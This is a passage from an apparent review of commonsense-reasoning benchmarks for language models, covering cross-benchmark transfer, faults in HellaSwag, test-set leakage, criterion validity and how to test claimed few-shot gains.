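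| Method | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples only | 70.6 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Triples retrieved from ATOMIC | 64.0 | 45.6 | 55.0 | 59.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.2 | 64.4 | 67.1 | 82.8 |
| Generated knowledge, no filter or voting | 78.4 | 69.4 | 72.7 | 82.2 |
| LINKED | 81.6 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 86.0 |

Generated knowledge alone accounts for 7.8 of the 11.0 points gained on WinoGrande and about half of the gain on the other benchmarks. Triples from the knowledge graph made the model much worse, probably because few were relevant to the question. Hoffmann and colleagues had also found no benefit from adding triples to their models' input.

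Only the gains on WinoGrande and PIQA are large compared with the margin of error for 500 questions, which is 3 to 4 points. The prompts allow GPT-3.5 to answer "None" if no option seems right, which always counts as a mistake, so stating some knowledge first may have produced these gains simply by making the model more likely to choose an option. The comparison with UNICORN is also unreliable, because UNICORN scored 27.2% on HellaSwag, close to chance, although HellaSwag was among its training tasks.

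LINKED doesn't remove the need for labels either. Li, Cao and colleagues trained its filter by checking whether GPT-3.5 answered correctly when given each piece of knowledge, which required 2,000 labelled questions per benchmark. On WinoGrande, an 11-billion-parameter T5 fine-tuned on 2,558 labelled examples scored 86.4%, nearly five points more than LINKED. Without the filter and voting, LINKED needs only the examples in its prompts and keeps most of its gain on WinoGrande.

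## Does a gain on one commonsense benchmark carry over to other tasks?

Researchers have mostly measured how labels affect accuracy on the benchmark that supplied them. If labels improve a model's common sense, its accuracy should also rise on other commonsense tasks. The most direct test, from 2020, found that RoBERTa models fine-tuned on one benchmark did only slightly better on others than RoBERTa without fine-tuning. A 2026 study compared 23 later models and found that high scores on commonsense benchmarks were associated with success on only a few other tasks.

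### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, fine-tuned a public RoBERTa system on each of five benchmarks (aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa and CycIC) and tested every resulting model on all five. CycIC questions usually have five answer options and sometimes require a little logic. In one question, Rob honoured Will while Cliff maligned him, and the solver has to say who made Will happy.

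The table gives accuracy in per cent. For comparison, it includes RoBERTa-large's scores without fine-tuning, as reported in Ma and colleagues' work on questions built from knowledge graphs.

| Fine-tuned on | Training questions | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQa | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 169,654 | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 44.2 |
| HellaSwag | 39,905 | 68.1 | 83.5 | 69.9 | 51.5 | 35.1 |
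| PIQA | 16,113 | 68.0 | 56.4 | 75.6 | 51.0 | 37.1 |
| Social IQa | 33,410 | 68.8 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 50.8 |
| CycIC | 6,570 | 62.8 | 49.0 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 81.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 65.5 | – | 67.6 | 47.3 | – |
| (Chance) | – | 50 | 25 | 50 | 33.3 | About 20 |

Kejriwal and Shen summarise each drop as a performance loss, the share of accuracy that disappears when the training set comes from another benchmark:

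$$PL = \frac{A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{same}}}$$

The losses range from 7% (trained on aNLI, tested on PIQA) to 57% (trained on HellaSwag, tested on CycIC). The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so a model that guessed every answer would lose only 34% on PIQA, compared with 75% on CycIC. If only accuracy above chance is counted, models trained on other benchmarks kept on average 70% of the score on PIQA, a little over half on aNLI and HellaSwag, 41% on Social IQa and 36% on CycIC.

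The drops are not due to chance. Kejriwal and Shen used paired t-tests to compare models on the same questions, and every difference was significant at the 99% level. They also used unpaired tests to compare one model's scores on two benchmarks. These are weaker evidence of how well a model generalises, because the benchmarks may differ in difficulty. One of the unpaired results also looks wrong. The HellaSwag model scored 83.5% on HellaSwag and 68.1% on aNLI, a gap of about 12 standard errors given the number of questions, but Kejriwal and Shen report it as not significant even at the 90% level.

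### Changed format or missing common sense?

Kejriwal and Shen argue that the losses can't be explained simply by PIQA being easy and CycIC hard, since all five models scored between 75% and 84% on the benchmarks they were trained on. They also reject the number of answer options as an explanation, because losses were mostly higher on Social IQa, which has three options, than on HellaSwag, which has four. They conclude that the most plausible remaining cause is dataset bias, meaning that each model had partly learned the peculiarities of its training benchmark.

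Differences in format may partly explain the weak transfer, since each benchmark lays out its questions differently. RoBERTa fine-tuned on the benchmark being tested was more accurate than RoBERTa without fine-tuning, by 16 points on aNLI, 8 on PIQA and 30 on Social IQa. Fine-tuning on a different benchmark changed accuracy by between −5 and +6 points. These comparisons are rough, because Ma and colleagues used word probabilities to score the model without fine-tuning, and the two RoBERTa systems weren't identical. Still, most of the gain from thousands of labels didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

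Some of that gain probably came from knowing the format. T5's PIQA results after RAINBOW training suggest that a model can learn the format from fewer than 100 labelled examples. Kejriwal and Shen gave their models no labelled examples from the new benchmark, so they couldn't tell whether a few dozen would have closed the gap.

The content of the training questions seems to have mattered little. HellaSwag and PIQA cover different material, and HellaSwag has more than twice as many training questions, but the models trained on each scored within two points of each other on aNLI, Social IQa and CycIQ. Better transfer is possible, though. Ma and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on questions made from ATOMIC, and it did better on aNLI, PIQA and Social IQa than any of Kejriwal and Shen's models that had been trained on a different benchmark.

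Kejriwal and Shen also looked at questions that one benchmark's own model answered correctly and all four other models got wrong. On aNLI and PIQA, the four always gave the same wrong answer. They had to, because each question has only two options, but Kejriwal and Shen suggest the agreement could be a sign of "choice bias", a preference for some options regardless of the question.

Shen and Kejriwal (2022) tested the idea properly in a follow-up, *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, by removing the question, replacing it with an unrelated one, or replacing the right option with one from elsewhere. RoBERTa still significantly preferred some options in all these tests. It also became less confident in the right answer when they added more wrong ones. As with PIQA's nonsensical solutions, these preferences are not necessarily mistakes.

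### Faults in HellaSwag

A gain may also fail to carry over because the first benchmark partly measures something other than commonsense. *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions. Claude found grammar or spelling errors in 39.7% of the prompts and in the wrong options of 39.4% of the questions, but in only 6.1% of the right options. It judged at least one wrong option nonsensical in 84.5% of the questions, and another option as good as the official answer in 21.1%.

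One question begins with a man sitting on a roof and has four possible endings. In the correct one, he pulls up roofing, but another, in which he rips tiles off, fits almost equally well. In the third he wraps skis, and in the fourth he holds a Rubik's cube.

The estimates differ in reliability. For a later version of the study, two people annotated 100 questions. They agreed on whether the prompt had a language error in 78% of cases, but on whether a wrong option was implausible in itself in only 40%. Their lists of equally good answers overlapped by 7%. Nearly four fifths of the prompts Claude marked as faulty come from video captions, and it marked 95.7% of the video-caption prompts as faulty. These prompts usually end partway through a sentence, for example after "He", so Claude may have counted some deliberate breaks as errors.

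Chizhov and colleagues then removed the question and tested ten models on the endings alone. On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same, and replacing the question with Latin filler text gave similar results. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong, so the models can't simply have memorised the right ones. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question isn't decisive in about 68% of cases and that HellaSwag can't accurately measure common sense.

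That conclusion goes too far, because a model can use the question when it has it and still give the same right answer without it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 84% with the question and 62% without it, a difference of 22 points. Without the question, it kept 63% of its above-chance accuracy, close to the 59% that Gopher kept. Length is another clue, as a small Llama model was right 72% of the time when the right ending was the longest and 59% of the time when a wrong ending was the longest.

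Chizhov and colleagues removed HellaSwag questions with language errors, doubtful answers or options of very different lengths, as well as those that at least seven of the ten models had answered without seeing the question. They call the remaining 1,525 questions GoldenSwag. The larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, while the smaller ones scored lower and fell below chance without seeing the question.

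The filter partly explains that last result, because it had removed the questions these same models could answer without help. New models would be a fairer test. GoldenSwag also covers less of everyday life, because the grammar check alone removed all but about 140 of the 3,243 video-caption questions. At least nine tenths of the remaining questions must come from how-to articles. PleIAs' *GoldenSwag* release includes the annotations, so other researchers can choose a less drastic filter.

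### Leaked and paraphrased questions

A score can also rise because test questions were in the pretraining text. *FLUX* (2026) reports a search of 62 million documents, about 60 billion tokens, for questions from nine benchmarks. The search found 82 from HellaSwag, eight from PIQA and three from WinoGrande. Even if all 82 belong to the HellaSwag validation set and a model memorised every one, its score would rise by less than a point. The search could miss reworded questions, and the largest models train on far more text. More extensive leakage can have a much larger effect. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that deliberately adding complete test sets late in training raised its models' final scores substantially.

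Memorisation doesn't explain why models do worse on paraphrased WinoGrande sentences. *WinoWhat* found none of the validation questions in The Pile, the Pythia models' training text, yet the largest Pythia model dropped from 63% on the original sentences to 52% on the paraphrases. Another corpus contained 22 of the questions, mostly because academic papers had quoted them as examples. Llama models trained on that corpus did not do significantly better on those 22, although a real advantage would be hard to detect with so few.

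*WinoWhat* also compares ten models on 100 questions from WinoGrande's test set and 100 from the original Winograd challenge, which appears widely online. The answers to WinoGrande's test set aren't public, so the researchers labelled those questions themselves. The table gives mean accuracy over the ten models.

| Source | Original sentences (%) | Paraphrased (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation | 68.7 | 59.4 | 9.3 |
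| WinoGrande test (100 questions) | 67.9 | 58.5 | 9.4 |
| Winograd (100 questions) | 81.9 | 58.0 | 23.9 |

On WinoGrande, the drop is the same whether or not the answers were public, so leaked answers can't be its main cause. The change in scoring method that came with the paraphrases is a more likely cause. The much larger drop on the Winograd problems suggests memorisation, although those problems also contain more word associations that a paraphrase could disturb.

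### Do benchmark scores predict success on other tasks?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) examines whether models that score well on commonsense benchmarks also do well on tasks that should need the same knowledge, which psychologists call criterion validity. The study tested 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights from six families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT. The newest models date from 2024.

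The models were tested on four benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA) and a revised version of each. WinoWhat and PIQA-RUP reword the questions, while GoldenSwag and a filtered Social IQa remove faulty ones. Three controls covered grammar, difficult science questions, and mathematics and logic. Eight further tasks provided an outside standard for comparison. In every test, the model's answer was the option with the highest average log-probability. Four tasks also had a correction for labels the model tended to score highly regardless of the question.

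To compare two rankings of $n$ models, Gevers and Daelemans used Spearman's correlation, where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also tested whether benchmark scores help to predict results for an unfamiliar family. A regression learned from five families and predicted the models of the sixth, and they repeated this with each family left out in turn. The baseline used only model size and the control scores. They then added the commonsense scores and measured

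$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a model's real score, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A negative value means that predicting the average for every model would have worked better.

The table shows accuracy and macro-F1. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the different answers, so a model gains little by always giving the most common one.

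| Task | What the model has to judge | Questions | Significant positive correlations? | Prediction for unseen families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a mistaken character believes | About 192 | Yes | $R^2$ of 0.48 (accuracy) and 0.27 (macro-F1) |
| TRIP | Physical events in short stories | About 100 | Yes | 0.45 and 0.40 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | About 201 | No | 0.24 and 0.08 |
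| SARC7 | Sarcasm | About 100 | Mainly for accuracy | Negative |
| Implicature | What a speaker implies | About 121 | No, several negative | Positive for macro-F1 only |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | About 64 | No, some negative | Positive for macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | Times in a dialogue | 60 | No | Positive for accuracy only |
| CEI | A speaker's feelings | 31 | No | Negative |

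The benchmarks are a poor guide for choosing a model for another task. On average, a model's accuracy rank on a benchmark differed from its accuracy rank on another task by about six places. If 23 models were ranked at random, the expected difference would be 7.7 places.

Even the high correlations may reflect general ability. WinoGrande correlated with False Beliefs at 0.88, but the mathematics and logic control also predicted False Beliefs. Pythia and OPT, which supply nine of the 23 models, are older and not instruction-tuned, so any two tests that separate older models from newer ones will correlate. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and the control scores, no correlation remained significant. But this analysis could have missed real correlations. If each family and control is a separate variable, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, even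 before correction for multiple tests.

The predictions for unseen families are better evidence that commonsense scores add something. On False Beliefs, adding these scores raised $R^2$ by 0.77, but more than a third of that gain only brought it from a baseline of −0.28 up to zero. The difficult science questions used as controls were probably too hard for the smaller models. If so, they measured general ability poorly, and the commonsense scores may have supplied the missing information about it. The published values also come from the best of three combinations of commonsense scores.

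Overall, the benchmarks also correlated less strongly with the tasks they most resemble than with other tasks. If Social IQa measured a separate social ability, for example, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones.

### Why repairing the benchmarks didn't help

Three of the four revisions hardly changed the ranking of the models, and they predicted performance on the other tasks about as well as the originals did. The table gives the average correlation with accuracy on the eight tasks.

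| Benchmark | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.379 | 0.373 |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQa | 0.279 | 0.282 |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 |

A fault in a benchmark changes how it ranks models only if it affects some models more than others. In the later version of their study, Chizhov and colleagues found that faults in HellaSwag's prompts and right answers lowered the scores of all the models they tested, while faults in its wrong options raised them. Removing the faulty questions can therefore change every score without changing the ranking. Models with 1 billion and 72 billion weights also differ so much in general ability that most changes to the questions would not change their order. If two benchmarks rank the models identically, they must correlate equally with every other task.

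WinoWhat changed the order of the models, but it was a worse predictor of performance on other tasks, especially False Beliefs, where the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.35. This is probably because many models score close to chance on WinoWhat. In the *WinoWhat* paper's tests, the OPT models scored between 53% and 58%, so small random differences could decide their order.

Noise in the outside tasks' results limits how well any benchmark could predict them. CEI has 31 questions, so each model's score has a margin of error of up to 18 points, and even a perfect measure of common sense would correlate poorly with scores that noisy.

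These findings come from comparing different models, whereas a few-shot study compares two versions of one model. Gevers and Daelemans didn't train any model to raise its benchmark score, so their results don't show how much of such a gain would carry over to other tasks. Kejriwal and Shen's results suggest that very little of it could.

### Testing a claimed few-shot gain

A convincing test would train the new method and its baseline on the same few labels from one benchmark, then test both on benchmarks from other sources. It would test both models first with no labels from the new benchmark, then with the same 32 or so labels from it. If the new method does better only on the first benchmark, it has probably learned patterns specific to that dataset. Better common sense becomes a more plausible explanation if the advantage remains on the other benchmarks after both models have seen the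 format.

WinoGrande, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA are suitable for testing whether a gain carries over because models have scored close to chance on them when shown only the answer options. A method that injects knowledge from ATOMIC or ConceptNet needs an additional benchmark, since Social IQa was built from ATOMIC and CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet. Giving credit on WinoGrande only when a model gets both twin sentences right would also keep a preference for one answer from being counted as knowledge.

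On PIQA and HellaSwag, researchers should test both models without the question as well. The gain that depends on the question is

$$G = (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{base}}) - (A_{\text{new}}^{\text{options}} - A_{\text{base}}^{\text{options}})$$

By this measure, Gopher did better than the 7-billion-parameter model in its family on WinoGrande but not on PIQA. A value near zero means the model got no better at connecting the option to the question, though it may have got better at rejecting nonsensical options.

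The controls should include tests of grammar and of academic knowledge. If these improve as much as the commonsense tasks, the method has made the model better in general or at multiple choice. A study of injected knowledge should also include the control with mismatched facts.

False Beliefs and TRIP are reasonable outside tasks, but Gevers and Daelemans used too few questions. If exactly one of two models is right on a fifth of $N$ questions, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about $1.96\sqrt{0.2/N}$. This is 0.9 points on HellaSwag's validation set, 2.0 on PIQA's and 8.8 on TRIP's 100 questions. The margin on TRIP is larger than most of the gains researchers have reported for injected knowledge with full training sets.
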